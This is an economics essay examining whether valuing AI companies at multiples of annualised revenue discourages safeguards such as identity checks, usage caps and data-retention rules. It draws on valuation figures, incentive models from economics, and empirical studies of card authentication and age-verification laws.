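# How revenue-multiple valuations discourage friction-adding safeguards at AI companies

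## How AI companies are valued and which safeguards slow sales

Investors in AI companies often judge the price of a share by annualised revenue, also called run-rate revenue, which is a company's recent sales scaled up to a full year (for instance, one month's sales times twelve). A company's revenue multiple is its valuation divided by its annualised revenue. In 2026, investors valued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at roughly 20 to 35 times annualised revenue.

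Some safeguards at AI companies make products slower, harder or less private to obtain or use. A company can ask for identity documents, limit how much a customer can use the product, turn some customers away, or keep records of what customers typed. These friction-adding safeguards can reduce sales immediately, while much of the benefit comes later or goes to people who never bought the product. This leads to the hypothesis that valuing companies at a multiple of revenue gives managers a reason to weaken or delay such safeguards.

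### New shares, old shares and who sets the price

In a primary round, a company sells new shares and keeps the money. Anthropic (2026) put its valuation in the Series H round of May 2026 at $965 billion, including the $65 billion of new money. The new investors therefore received about 6.7% of the company. At a valuation of $800 billion, the same $65 billion would have bought them 8.1%, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller percentage. A company that needs cash therefore has good reason to care about its valuation even if nobody there plans to sell shares.

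In a secondary sale, employees or earlier investors sell shares they already own, and the company receives nothing. Private companies often organise these sales as tender offers, in which staff can sell at a stated price. A stock-market listing can include both new shares sold by the company and existing shares sold by their holders. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, offers both and states that Anthropic "will not receive any proceeds" from the sale of existing holders' shares.

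OpenAI planned an employee tender at $852 billion, the valuation from its March 2026 round. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the private-markets research firm PitchBook, calls such valuations "administered prices" because they don't require agreement among many buyers and sellers. In *OpenAI*, Rolfes (2026) expected outsiders to watch the tender price as they would a public company's closing share price.

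Buyers in these private sales see few audited figures. Shortly before Anthropic filed its S-1, an interview in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the company's numbers "all over the place" and added, "we don't even know how Anthropic tracks them." Annualised revenue was one of the few figures the company published regularly.

Growth is the other reason for using run-rate revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The May valuation was 210 times that, a multiple that is of little help in pricing a company whose revenue had since grown several times over. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the run-rate figures from Anthropic's announcements: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February 2026, over $30 billion in April and over $47 billion in May. He thinks they are trustworthy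 because lying to investors who have just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud.

That is a fair argument against the figures being invented, but it doesn't settle what they measure. Run-rate revenue falls outside GAAP, the American accounting rules, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that companies define it differently. Most annualise recent revenue, but some annualise recent bookings, which are orders customers have placed.

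### The formula, with an example

The only detailed account of how Anthropic annualizes its revenue comes from one unnamed person, whom Karen Kwok cited for Reuters Breakingviews in May 2026 and whom Willison (2026) quoted. According to this person, Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and multiplies by 13, which covers 364 days. It then adds 12 times its monthly subscription income.

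Suppose a company sold $200 million of consumption-priced service in the last 28 days and collects $50 million a month in subscriptions. Its annualised revenue is $2.6 billion plus $0.6 billion, or $3.2 billion. If it then cuts off a customer who was spending $10 million every 28 days, four weeks later it has lost $10 million in sales, and its annualised revenue has dropped by $130 million.

A short burst of spending inflates annualised revenue. Willison repeats an Axios anecdote in which an AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. He notes that multiplying this by twelve adds $6 billion of annualised revenue, about an eighth of the $47 billion Anthropic had just announced. The story is third-hand, and nobody has shown that the month fell within the period Anthropic used to calculate its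 figure. But it illustrates a problem with the measure, which is that a usage limit can lower annualised revenue by preventing spending that would never have lasted a year.

### Two multiples and why they are hard to compare

Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 was 20.5 times its sales of $47 billion. In July, Rolfes divided OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by $25 billion in sales and got a multiple of 34.1. On those figures, investors were paying two-thirds more per dollar of sales for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

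Much of that gap comes from accounting. Both companies sell through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Amazon, which keep part of what the customer pays. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Anthropic's method gives gross revenue and OpenAI's gives net revenue. Both comply with GAAP. A company reports gross revenue if it regards itself as the principal in the sale, with control of the customer relationship and responsibility for delivering the product, and net revenue if it regards itself as an agent in another company's sale. The $100 example comes from the accounting professor Francine McKenna and appears in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

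Rolfes tried reducing Anthropic's revenue figure by 30% to put it on a net basis. This lowers it from $47 billion to about $33 billion and raises the multiple to 29, much closer to OpenAI's 34. The accounting also affects how much revenue a safeguard appears to lose. If the cloud provider keeps $20 of each $100, turning away a $100 customer reduces gross revenue by $100 and net revenue by $80, though the company gives up the same cash either way.

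Timing also distorts the comparison. OpenAI's $25 billion revenue figure fits the spring better than July, because *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at around $55 billion at the end of the first quarter, when Anthropic alone had about $30 billion. It puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion by late August, which makes the March valuation only about 21 times revenue. A private company's multiple can fall by a third in this way between funding rounds, because sales grow every month while the valuation stays fixed.

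### The October 2026 correction

In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. On 8 October Mills corrected this to $50 billion. The higher number came from information shared with investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic on the same terms. Her sources described it as an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales. The $20 billion difference came entirely from a change of definition, not from a loss of customers.

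AI stocks nevertheless fell on the news, as Wheatley (2026) reported that day in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. OpenAI was then seeking new money, originally at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. About two weeks after the correction, Dina (2026) reported a cut to $1.25 trillion in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. OpenAI raised $11 billion at that valuation in early November, according to a Bloomberg report that appears in Talk Fuse's *OpenAI secures $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

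The numbers only loosely fit the idea that investors applied a fixed revenue multiple. The revenue figure fell by 29%, while the valuation fell by 17%. A valuation of $1.5 trillion on $70 billion of revenue implies a multiple of about 21, which would have valued OpenAI at about $1.07 trillion on the lower revenue figure. The order of events also doesn't prove that the correction caused the valuation cut, and the investors closest to the deal may have known the net figure all along.

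### Where valuations stand now

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) puts the company's valuation at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that employees and others have the right to receive. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, and closed just above $97. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic counted 1.127 billion shares sold, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price.

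The following week the price touched $73.85. On 30 November it closed at $106.45, its highest close up to then (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which is a firmer figure than a run rate. The table multiplies this by four and uses the result, $68 billion, for the two most recent Anthropic rows. For the valuation in the last row, it scales the $1.5 trillion by the change in share price.

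| Company and date | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 round | $852 billion | $25 billion (net) | 34 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 round | $965 billion | $47 billion (gross) | 20.5 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 round | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (net) | 25 |
| Anthropic, offer price, 18 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (gross) | 22 |
| Anthropic, close on 30 November 2026 | about $1.9 trillion | $68 billion (gross) | 28 |

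Anthropic's multiple moved from just under 20 at the November low to 28 within days, on the same quarter's sales, so investors were reacting mostly to something other than revenue already earned. A multiple describes what investors paid, and they don't apply the same one to every company. In private markets, Rolfes listed xAI in July at 78 times annualised revenue and SSI, a lab with no revenue, at $32 billion.

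Mills expects public investors to prefer actual revenue to annualised figures, which she considers far more suitable for early-stage startups. If she is right, going public should weaken the effect of the run-rate formula but won't eliminate it, because turning away a customer also reduces the revenue in a company's quarterly accounts.

### Four kinds of safeguard

**Onboarding checks** require new customers to prove who they are before service begins, with a phone number, an identity document or a business registration. The best-known example is the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that financial firms must carry out. Onboarding checks target the anonymity that lets a banned user return under another name or one person run several hundred accounts. The company loses revenue when honest customers abandon sign-up or never start it. This loss is hard to see because people who never became customers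 don't appear in the company's financial records.

A **usage cap** limits how much, how fast or for what purpose a customer may use the product. It targets harm that requires volume, such as automated fraud or copying a model by harvesting its answers in bulk. The lost revenue comes from the heaviest users, after they have joined. If they pay by consumption, their spending is the part of revenue that Anthropic's reported formula multiplies by 13. Caps are hard to interpret as evidence, though, because companies also use them to ration computing capacity. If a company cannot serve all its demand, capping one customer frees capacity for another, and the cap may not reduce revenue.

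With **customer screening and refusal**, the company asks who customers are and what they intend, before or during service, and refuses some of them. This can catch customers whose documents are genuine but whose purpose is dangerous, such as a front company for a state hacking group, which an identity check alone would let through. When the company refuses a customer, it loses the whole account at once, either before signing or on the day it ends the service. Some of the lost revenue is flagged revenue, meaning money from customers the company has already identified as breaking its rules.

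**Monitoring and retention rules** let the company inspect how customers use a model, or require it to store their prompts and outputs for a time. They are meant to catch misuse that becomes visible only across many requests that each look harmless. They conflict with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs. A law firm or hospital with duties of confidentiality may then refuse the new model and stay on an older one or switch to a competitor. The company then loses revenue at upgrade or renewal, often from large accounts.

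There is already a hint of this last effect. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, much more slowly than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's model Fable among the reasons, along with customers' dislike of several other Claude models, a strong rival model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

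### The hypothesis as a chain

For revenue multiples to discourage safeguards, four things have to be true in sequence.

1. The safeguard cuts revenue. Comparing customers who met the check with similar customers who did not would show by how much. The link breaks if the people who leave would have spent little, or if others take their place.
2. Investors mark the company down for it. The evidence would be lower prices after a company announces a safeguard, or analysts who subtract the lost sales from their valuations. The link breaks if investors regard the loss as trivial, or as a fair price for fewer lawsuits and more trust from large customers.
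3. Managers foresee the markdown. Filings, internal messages and testimony can show this, and so can surveys of executives.
4. Managers weaken or delay the safeguard as a result. If so, policies should loosen or stall ahead of funding rounds and tender offers more often than at other times.

The October correction is relevant only to the second link, and only partly. Investors seem to have cared about the lower revenue figure, but it fell because of accounting, and they might treat sales lost to an identity check quite differently. Any markdown for such lost sales will also be hard to detect in Anthropic's share price, because the price can rise by more than 40% from one week's low to the next week's close.

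On the third link, managers show signs of paying close attention to valuation. In June 2026 advisers reportedly told OpenAI's management that the company could list that year at less than $1 trillion or wait until 2027 to defend the full amount. The chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly rejected any cut to the target. Rolfes then calculated that a $1 trillion valuation would require annualised revenue of $29 billion at OpenAI's own multiple, or $49 billion at Anthropic's. Once a valuation target becomes a sales target, anything that slows sales makes it harder to meet. This evidence does not show that managers have dropped safeguards as a result.

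Anthropic's governance should weaken the fourth link. As a public benefit corporation, it is legally required to balance stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board, and the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders who dislike a costly safeguard can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. But Anthropic still needs money. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing, and a lower share price makes raising more money more expensive.

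The ordinary wish to sell is a rival explanation, because any business that wants sales has a reason to dislike friction, however its investors value it. A company that drops an identity check because customers hate it demonstrates the first link and perhaps the outcome of the fourth, with no investor involved. Evidence against the multiple itself has to show pressure beyond that wish, such as safeguards that weaken just before a financing and recover afterwards, or that weaken more at companies whose investors pay more for each dollar of sales.

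## Economic theory: when lost revenue lowers a company's value

If investors value a company at a fixed multiple of its annualised revenue, its valuation is V = M × R, where R is annualised revenue and M is the multiple. Suppose a safeguard such as a new identity check turns away customers who would have spent $100 million every 28 days, which lowers R by $1.3 billion. At a multiple of 20, V falls by $26 billion, although the company has lost only $100 million in sales after the first 28 days.

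But M may rise above 20 if investors think the check makes the remaining revenue safer. If a safeguard costs 5% of revenue, V stays the same if M rises about 5.3%, from 20 to 21.05 (20/0.95). A 10% loss requires a rise of 11.1%, and a 20% loss requires 25%. In general, if a safeguard costs a share c of revenue, V stays the same if M rises by a fraction c/(1 − c).

### Where the multiple comes from

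Investors pay for revenue because they expect profit from it. Suppose a company keeps a fraction m of its revenue as profit, and its revenue grows at a yearly rate g. Investors discount later profits at a yearly rate r, because they would rather have money now. Each year there is also a chance h that a disaster, a lawsuit or a ban makes the company's shares worthless.

This year's profit is mR. Seen from today, growth makes each later year's expected profit larger than the one before, while discounting and the risk of ruin make it smaller. If r + h is greater than g, the stream shrinks at a rate of about r + h − g a year. An endless stream that shrinks at a steady rate is worth its first payment divided by that rate, so:

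V = mR / (r + h − g), and therefore M = m / (r + h − g).

For a company with a margin of 0.30, a discount rate of 0.10, growth of 0.06 and a yearly chance of ruin of 0.01, M is 0.30/0.05, or 6. A safeguard that halves the chance of ruin to 0.005 raises M to 0.30/0.045, or 6.67. The company is therefore worth more with the safeguard if it reduces revenue by less than 10%.

AI companies have multiples much higher than 6, which ought to make their investors care more about ruin. If growth in the same example is 0.095, M is 20, and halving the chance of ruin lifts it to 30, enough to offset the loss of a third of revenue. Investors who pay 20 times revenue are paying mostly for profits many years away, which a disaster would wipe out. The exact figures mean little, since no company grows at 9.5% forever and small changes in the inputs change M a lot. Safeguards that slow growth can therefore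 lower M a lot too. If the identity check lowers annual growth by half a percentage point, it cancels the whole gain from halving the risk.

The formula also shows how a fixed multiple can mislead when some customers are unprofitable. Suppose a subscriber pays $100 a month and uses $150 of computing. A usage cap that drives this subscriber away raises profit by $50 a month. But an investor who values the company at 20 times annual revenue would lower the valuation by $24,000, which is 20 times the $1,200 a year the subscriber paid.

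### Why a lower risk may not raise the price

Investors who knew h would reward any safeguard that was worth its cost to the company. Revenue multiples would discourage such a safeguard only if something else went wrong.

Selling early doesn't by itself give shareholders a reason to oppose a long-term investment. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that, in a perfect market, the share price rises before the investment pays off, so shareholders can gain without waiting. An employee who sold a week after the identity check began would benefit too, provided buyers recognised the check's long-term value.

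Buyers will often fail to recognise it, because h is hard to observe. A company with a 1% yearly chance of ruin has a 95% chance of surviving five years, and a company with a 0.5% chance has a 97.5% chance. Investors therefore learn almost nothing from five years of survival about which kind of company they own, whereas they can see lost sales within a month. If investors leave M at 6, the safeguard that costs 10% of revenue lowers the valuation by 10%. Anyone who sells this year is worse off, though shareholders who stay for decades may still come out ahead.

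Volatile share prices could add to the problem. *Shareholder Trading Practices* lists trading unrelated to a company's prospects as one likely way for short holding periods to harm investment, because the resulting volatility could raise the return investors demand. If r in the example rises from 0.10 to 0.15, halving the chance of ruin offsets a revenue loss of only 5%. A higher required return would discourage every investment that pays off late, including research and new data centres, so it gives no special reason to expect weak safeguards.

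Better information doesn't correct valuations for harm to outsiders, because the h in the formula covers only losses that reach the company. If criminals use a model to defraud strangers and nobody traces the fraud to the model, h doesn't change, and a perfectly informed investor would still value the company less for turning the criminals away. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images made without the subject's consent, where the harm falls on the victims rather than the developer. According to the report, existing liability law may not fix this, because developers, application builders and users share responsibility and victims struggle to link their harm to a particular design choice.

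In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) finds the same divide in the economic literature on accidents. Markets give companies some reason to avoid hurting their customers, who will pay less for a dangerous product, but little reason to avoid hurting third parties, who depend on liability law. Trout works for an AI insurance firm and argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, but this part of his argument rests on standard economic models.

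Liability law also has a limit, because a company can't pay out more than it has. In 2025, Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might not survive a sudden $20 billion judgment. That has changed for at least Anthropic, because it had $131 billion in hand before its listing. Trout considered this limit less important than the race for market share.

He also describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail either by causing an accident and owing more than it can pay, or by running out of money because business is poor. A company that mainly fears accidents may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes too little, because spending on care makes that more likely. In the formula, a safeguard lowers the part of h that comes from accidents and may raise the part that comes from running out of money. An AI company that loses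 billions a year and depends on its next funding round could reasonably decide that the lost sales are the greater danger.

### Rewarding what shows up in the figures

So far the manager has simply maximised the share price. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens inside an organisation when one part of a job is easy to measure and another isn't. Their first example is teachers' pay. Critics fear that if it depends on test scores, teachers will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. A fixed salary might serve pupils better, even though test scores measure the tested skills well.

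In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer offers a wage that rises with whatever results the employer can observe. The worker chooses the effort at which pay most exceeds the burden of the work. In the version they study most closely, that burden depends only on total effort, so an hour is equally burdensome on any task. Any reward for a measured task therefore pulls hours away from an unmeasured one. They conclude that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for tasks that compete with it.

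At an AI company planning a tender offer, selling is the task that gets measured. Staff own shares, which investors price on annualised revenue, and within months the staff can turn a higher price into cash. Preventing misuse takes time away from selling. An engineer can spend the month shortening the sign-up form or improving the detection of forged documents, but only the shorter form will raise R before the tender, because preventing a fraud adds no revenue.

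Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies besides weaker rewards. The employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, or forbid certain behaviour. They regard rules as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. The tender company could give a separate team the power to refuse customers and forbid anyone to loosen a check in the months before the sale. Separation works less well if that team's members plan to sell their own shares in the same tender.

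Holmstrom and Milgrom's model has an employer who designs the reward, but no one designs a share price. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) addresses this gap with a model in which a manager divides effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins, and plans to sell some shares soon. Investors trying to judge the manager's ability learn most from the task the manager is working hardest on, because a poor result on a neglected task reveals little. If they believe the company is pursuing growth, they give sales figures more weight, which gives the manager more reason to pursue growth.

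Investors' focus on sales and a company's pursuit of growth justify each other. Aghion and Stein show that a company can keep pursuing growth after it should have shifted effort to cutting costs, because the shift would disappoint investors who are watching sales. When the company does shift, it does so too abruptly. Aghion and Stein cite the analysts covering Amazon, who looked almost entirely at growth until about the end of 1999 and then turned to costs and margins.

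The model doesn't cover safeguards, but it suggests that investors may rely less on revenue multiples as AI companies mature. A company known for putting other things ahead of growth might also avoid some of the pressure, because its investors would infer less from a weak quarter.

### Inflating a figure that buyers already distrust

Sophisticated buyers don't necessarily solve the problem. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers who want a high share price can have reason to sacrifice the future for this year's results even if they can't systematically fool the stock market. Many economists have argued that such managers would have no reason to do so.

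In Stein's model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which is noise. Investors see only the total. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by neglecting services that keep customers loyal, and investors can't see them do it. But investors know managers are tempted to do this, so they work out how much managers will inflate earnings and subtract that amount from the reported figure.

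Managers inflate earnings anyway, because investors deduct the same amount whatever an individual manager does, and so penalise an honest manager for inflation that never took place. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers were honest and investors believed them, but this would break down as soon as a manager took advantage of the trust.

The damage depends on the fraction of their shares that managers will sell at today's price, s, and on the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones, w. Managers will keep inflating until one more dollar of earnings now costs the company this much next year:

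(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + sw/r).

With a discount rate of 10% and no planned share sales, managers will give up $1.10, which is the right rate of exchange for the company. If they plan to sell a tenth of their shares, they will give up $1.83 when w is 0.5 and $1.34 when w is 0.1.

The same logic applies to safeguards and a tender offer. Suppose a company would report annualised revenue of $3.2 billion, and buyers of its shares pay 20 times revenue. It has an identity check ready that would reduce sales by $10 million every 28 days, or $130 million a year. Buyers suspect that companies delay such checks until after a tender, so they deduct $130 million from whatever annualised revenue the company reports.

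If the company delays the check, buyers see revenue of $3.2 billion, count it as $3.07 billion and value the company at $61.4 billion. If it introduces the check on time, they see $3.07 billion, count it as $2.94 billion and value the company at $58.8 billion. Delay therefore raises the valuation by $2.6 billion, even though it deceives nobody. Employees selling 5% of the company would together receive $130 million more.

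Stein uses the fraction s for managers' personal share sales and also for the pressure on a company that must issue new shares because it can't fund its plans from its own cash. A primary round can therefore have the same effect as a tender, especially at a company with large commitments and little cash in reserve. Founders who plan to keep their shares for decades, at a company with plenty of cash, would have little reason to delay the check.

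Stein expected start-ups to feel less pressure than mature companies. Investors can learn little about the future of a biotechnology firm with no product from its current earnings, so w is low. A money manager told him that analysts of such firms joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Investors in AI companies do worry about current revenue, so w could be high for revenue even at a company that makes no profit. Noise in monthly revenue should lower w, because a sensible buyer won't put much weight on a single month if one client's runaway bill can add billions to the annualised figure.

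Stein's argument also depends on buyers being unable to verify why sales fell. If the tender company can prove that the check began on a certain date and cost $10 million in sales, buyers have no reason to make the deduction. *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment...* (Bebchuk and Stole, 1994) shows that the effect also depends on what investors can see. Managers who care about today's share price invest too little in the long term when investors can't see how much they invest, and too much when investors can see the amount but not how productive it is.

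For AI companies, this would mean that the incentive to keep a safeguard depends on whether buyers can see it. Anyone can find out whether a company asks for identity documents, but outsiders can't easily tell how suspicious an account must look before the company closes it, or how many people review the alerts. A company seeking a high price might therefore announce an impressive identity check and quietly close fewer suspicious accounts.

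Share price evidence is also hard to interpret. Economists had cited price rises after investment announcements as proof that markets don't punish long-term thinking. Stein replied that managers under pressure approve only unusually good projects, so investors should welcome the ones they hear about. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose share price rises when it announces a safeguard may still have been under pressure and shelved several weaker but worthwhile ones.

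### Customers who will pay for safety

A safeguard could raise revenue by attracting customers who prefer a safer supplier. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing businesses. In his example, the businesses are travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, and Tsoy assumes that nobody blames the provider.

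The provider first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for travellers. More safety data reduces accidents, but each addition helps less than the last. A safer model saves an agency money, so the agency will pay more for it. The provider therefore profits from safety even though it bears none of the accident costs.

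The provider may still spend too little, because it collects only part of the benefit. Suppose $8 million of extra training would save the agencies $12 million. If the provider had enough bargaining power to collect half of that saving, it would earn $6 million, so it would skip the training, even though the training would leave the provider and agencies together $4 million better off. The agencies would be willing to pay for it together, but each bargains over its own fee. Tsoy finds that the provider spends more on safety when it has more customers, when accidents cost them more, and when it charges a subscription instead of a fee per token (a token is a small piece of text). Competition among the agencies generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

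This is good evidence against the idea that safety always reduces sales, but it applies less well to safeguards that add friction. Tsoy assumes that more safety spending never makes the AI model less useful. That is reasonable for training a chatbot to avoid toxic language, but much less reasonable for an identity check or a rule that ends zero data retention. His analysis has a single provider, so customers who dislike a safeguard can't go to a rival. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, and the accidents it covers hurt the businesses that buy the AI model, which gives them a strong reason to pay for prevention. A hospital might well pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes and still refuse to let the provider store its prompts.

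Even when customers bear the risk, they have to be able to recognise a safer product. Trout's review of the literature finds that companies take less care when buyers can't judge safety. When buyers can judge it and products are close substitutes, companies may compete so hard for customers that they take more care than is efficient. The identity check at a company selling to banks could be an example of this second case, if banks want a supplier with few criminals among its users.

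### When computing capacity is scarce

The losses described so far assume that no other customer replaces a refused one, which may not be true when computing capacity is short. Suppose a company can serve $200 million of demand every 28 days, but its customers want $230 million. If it refuses $20 million of suspicious business, it can sell the freed capacity to waiting customers, and its revenue stays at $200 million. If it refuses $50 million, only $180 million of demand remains, and it loses $20 million. The company loses revenue only on refusals beyond the $30 million of demand it already could not serve. In Tsoy's main model, by contrast, the provider can always serve more customers at the same cost per token, so no customers are left waiting.

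Waiting customers may not fully replace the lost revenue. They may pay less for the same computing, or take months to sign contracts, in which case annualised revenue still dips before a tender. An identity check also shortens the queue, because some waiting customers will refuse it too. The protection lasts only as long as the shortage, so a company that adopts strict screening while its data centres are full will lose revenue from it when new ones open. Its decision to keep or drop the screening then is a better test of its willingness to give up revenue than anything it does during the shortage.

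### One company or all of them

A company that is alone in adopting a safeguard loses some customers to rivals. Bengio and colleagues note that a careful developer can lose market share this way when it delays for extra testing. Suppose companies A and B are each worth 100, and each has customers worth 5 who object to identity checks. If only one company adopts a check, customers worth 4 move to the other and the rest stop using AI products. If both adopt one, the customers worth 4 stay. The check also adds 3 to the value of any company that adopts it, because it lowers the risk of ruin and investors recognise this.

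| Who adopts the check | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 98 | 104 |
| B only | 104 | 98 |
| Both | 102 | 102 |

Whatever B does, A is worth more without the check, and the same is true for B. Without a rule, neither adopts it and both stay at 100. If a rule required both to adopt it, each would be worth 102. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many customers leave and where they go, which would have to be measured. If the check were worth 6 to each company, both would adopt it without a rule.

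A binding rule also helps with the problem Stein identified. Investors may wonder whether a company's product is becoming less competitive if its sales fall after it alone introduces a check. When every company introduces the same check in the same month, investors know why sales fell and can compare the companies as before. The rule also protects outsiders better, since a fraudster whom one company refuses would face the same check at the others.

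Reputation gives companies another reason to want common rules. Trout warns that one serious accident could damage the whole AI industry, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged nuclear power. A company that prevents such an accident protects its competitors for free, so each company has too little reason to pay for prevention on its own.

Companies may still oppose a common rule. Tsoy finds that in his model a minimum safety standard never reduces total safety investment, and a moderate one can raise the combined profits of the provider and its customers. But a strict standard lowers profits and might drive the provider out of the market. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes that result partly to the model's omission of competition between the provider's customers.

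The rule's effect also depends on whom it covers. If it binds American companies but not foreign ones, or exempts models that anyone can download and run, customers who object to the check can still switch to a supplier without it. In the example, a rule that binds A and B but not an equally good third supplier would again cost each of them 5 in lost customers for a benefit of 3. Bengio and colleagues note that governments face a similar choice, since a country that slows its own developers may worry that others won't do the same.

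## Measured effects of identity checks and other friction on customers

When a company starts asking for identity documents, it matters both how many customers leave and where they go. Lost customers may be deterred, meaning they give up the product altogether, or displaced, meaning they switch to a supplier without the check. Some people only appear to leave because they keep using the service but hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another state or country.

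In the invented example of companies A and B, four out of five customers who objected switched and one gave up. The best real measurements come from card payments, pornography sites and online advertising. Checks in these industries began at different times in different places, so researchers could compare customers who faced a check with customers who didn't. They could not assign checks at random, as they would assign treatments in a drug trial.

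### What abandonment rates leave out

Online shoppers in Europe often have to prove that a card is theirs through 3-D Secure, a system that opens a window from their bank at checkout and asks for a password or a one-time code. PayPal told European regulators that shoppers abandoned an extra 40% of transactions after 3-D Secure was introduced. Adyen, a payment processor, put abandonment at 44% in the United States and 55% in Brazil. Ardizzi (2017), in *Innovation in customer authentication methods, card-based internet payments and user experience*, points out that such figures reflect the firms' own point of view and that nobody can assess the methods behind them.

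An abandonment rate counts attempts, so it can be much higher than the share of sales a shop loses. Suppose 100 shoppers reach an identity check and 25 give up. If 10 of them buy on a later attempt, 6 pay another way and 2 were using stolen cards, the shop has lost 7 legitimate sales.

Firms that sell a remedy have a reason to quote the 25 figure. In a press release on Netimperative, the fraud-prevention firm Riskified warned that anything interfering with checkout could drive customers away, then advertised its own product as a solution. Lobby groups have a similar motive. The Free Speech Coalition represents the adult industry and fought the Texas age-check law in court. Its paper *The Real Effect of State Age Verification Laws* claims that 97% of visitors refuse to verify their age on adult sites.

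### Online card payments in Italy

Ardizzi, an economist at the Bank of Italy, had better data, from half-yearly reports by 58 card issuers between 2011 and 2016. The reports covered about 80% of Italian online credit card payments. He tested whether spending per card grew more slowly at an issuer as more of its payments went through 3-D Secure, controlling for yearly trends and lasting differences between issuers.

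Each one-percentage-point rise in the share of authenticated payments was associated with about 0.3% less online spending per card. If the relationship holds over the whole range, moving from checking no payments to checking all of them would reduce an issuer's online spending per card by about 29%, with a statistical margin of roughly 12% to 42%. The number of online card payments in Italy was growing by about 20% a year, so these losses are relative to what spending would otherwise have been.

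Issuers chose when to promote the system, which weakens the result. If some did so because fraud was rising, the fraud itself may have discouraged shoppers. Some of the lost spending may also have stayed with the same issuers. Up to 2014, most prepaid cards lacked the check, and Ardizzi found signs that customers spent more on them where credit card checks were common, though only in some versions of his analysis.

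Thieves account for far too little card spending to explain a fall of this size, so most of the lost customers must have been honest. Ardizzi didn't measure whether fraud fell.

His data also end before September 2019, when the European Union began requiring strong customer authentication, which is proof from at least two of three categories: something the customer knows, has or is. For online payments, the European Commission describes a one-time password that works only for a particular amount and recipient. Ardizzi's estimate can't show whether the loss shrank as banks and shops adapted. They could adapt because regulators allowed exemptions for payments that looked low-risk, such as those that fit a customer's usual pattern. A check on only suspicious payments should prevent fewer honest sales than a check on every payment.

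### Age checks in American states

Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, typically by checking an identity document. Pornhub, the largest site, introduced a check in Louisiana but blocked all visitors in nearly every other state with such a law. XVideos, a Czech-owned rival, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google searches to measure how people responded to state age-verification laws. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then used states without a law to estimate how many searches people in the other states would have made without one. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than estimated, while searches for XVideos were 48.1% higher and searches for VPNs were 23.6% higher. The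 results were in the same direction across 3,200 alternative estimates.

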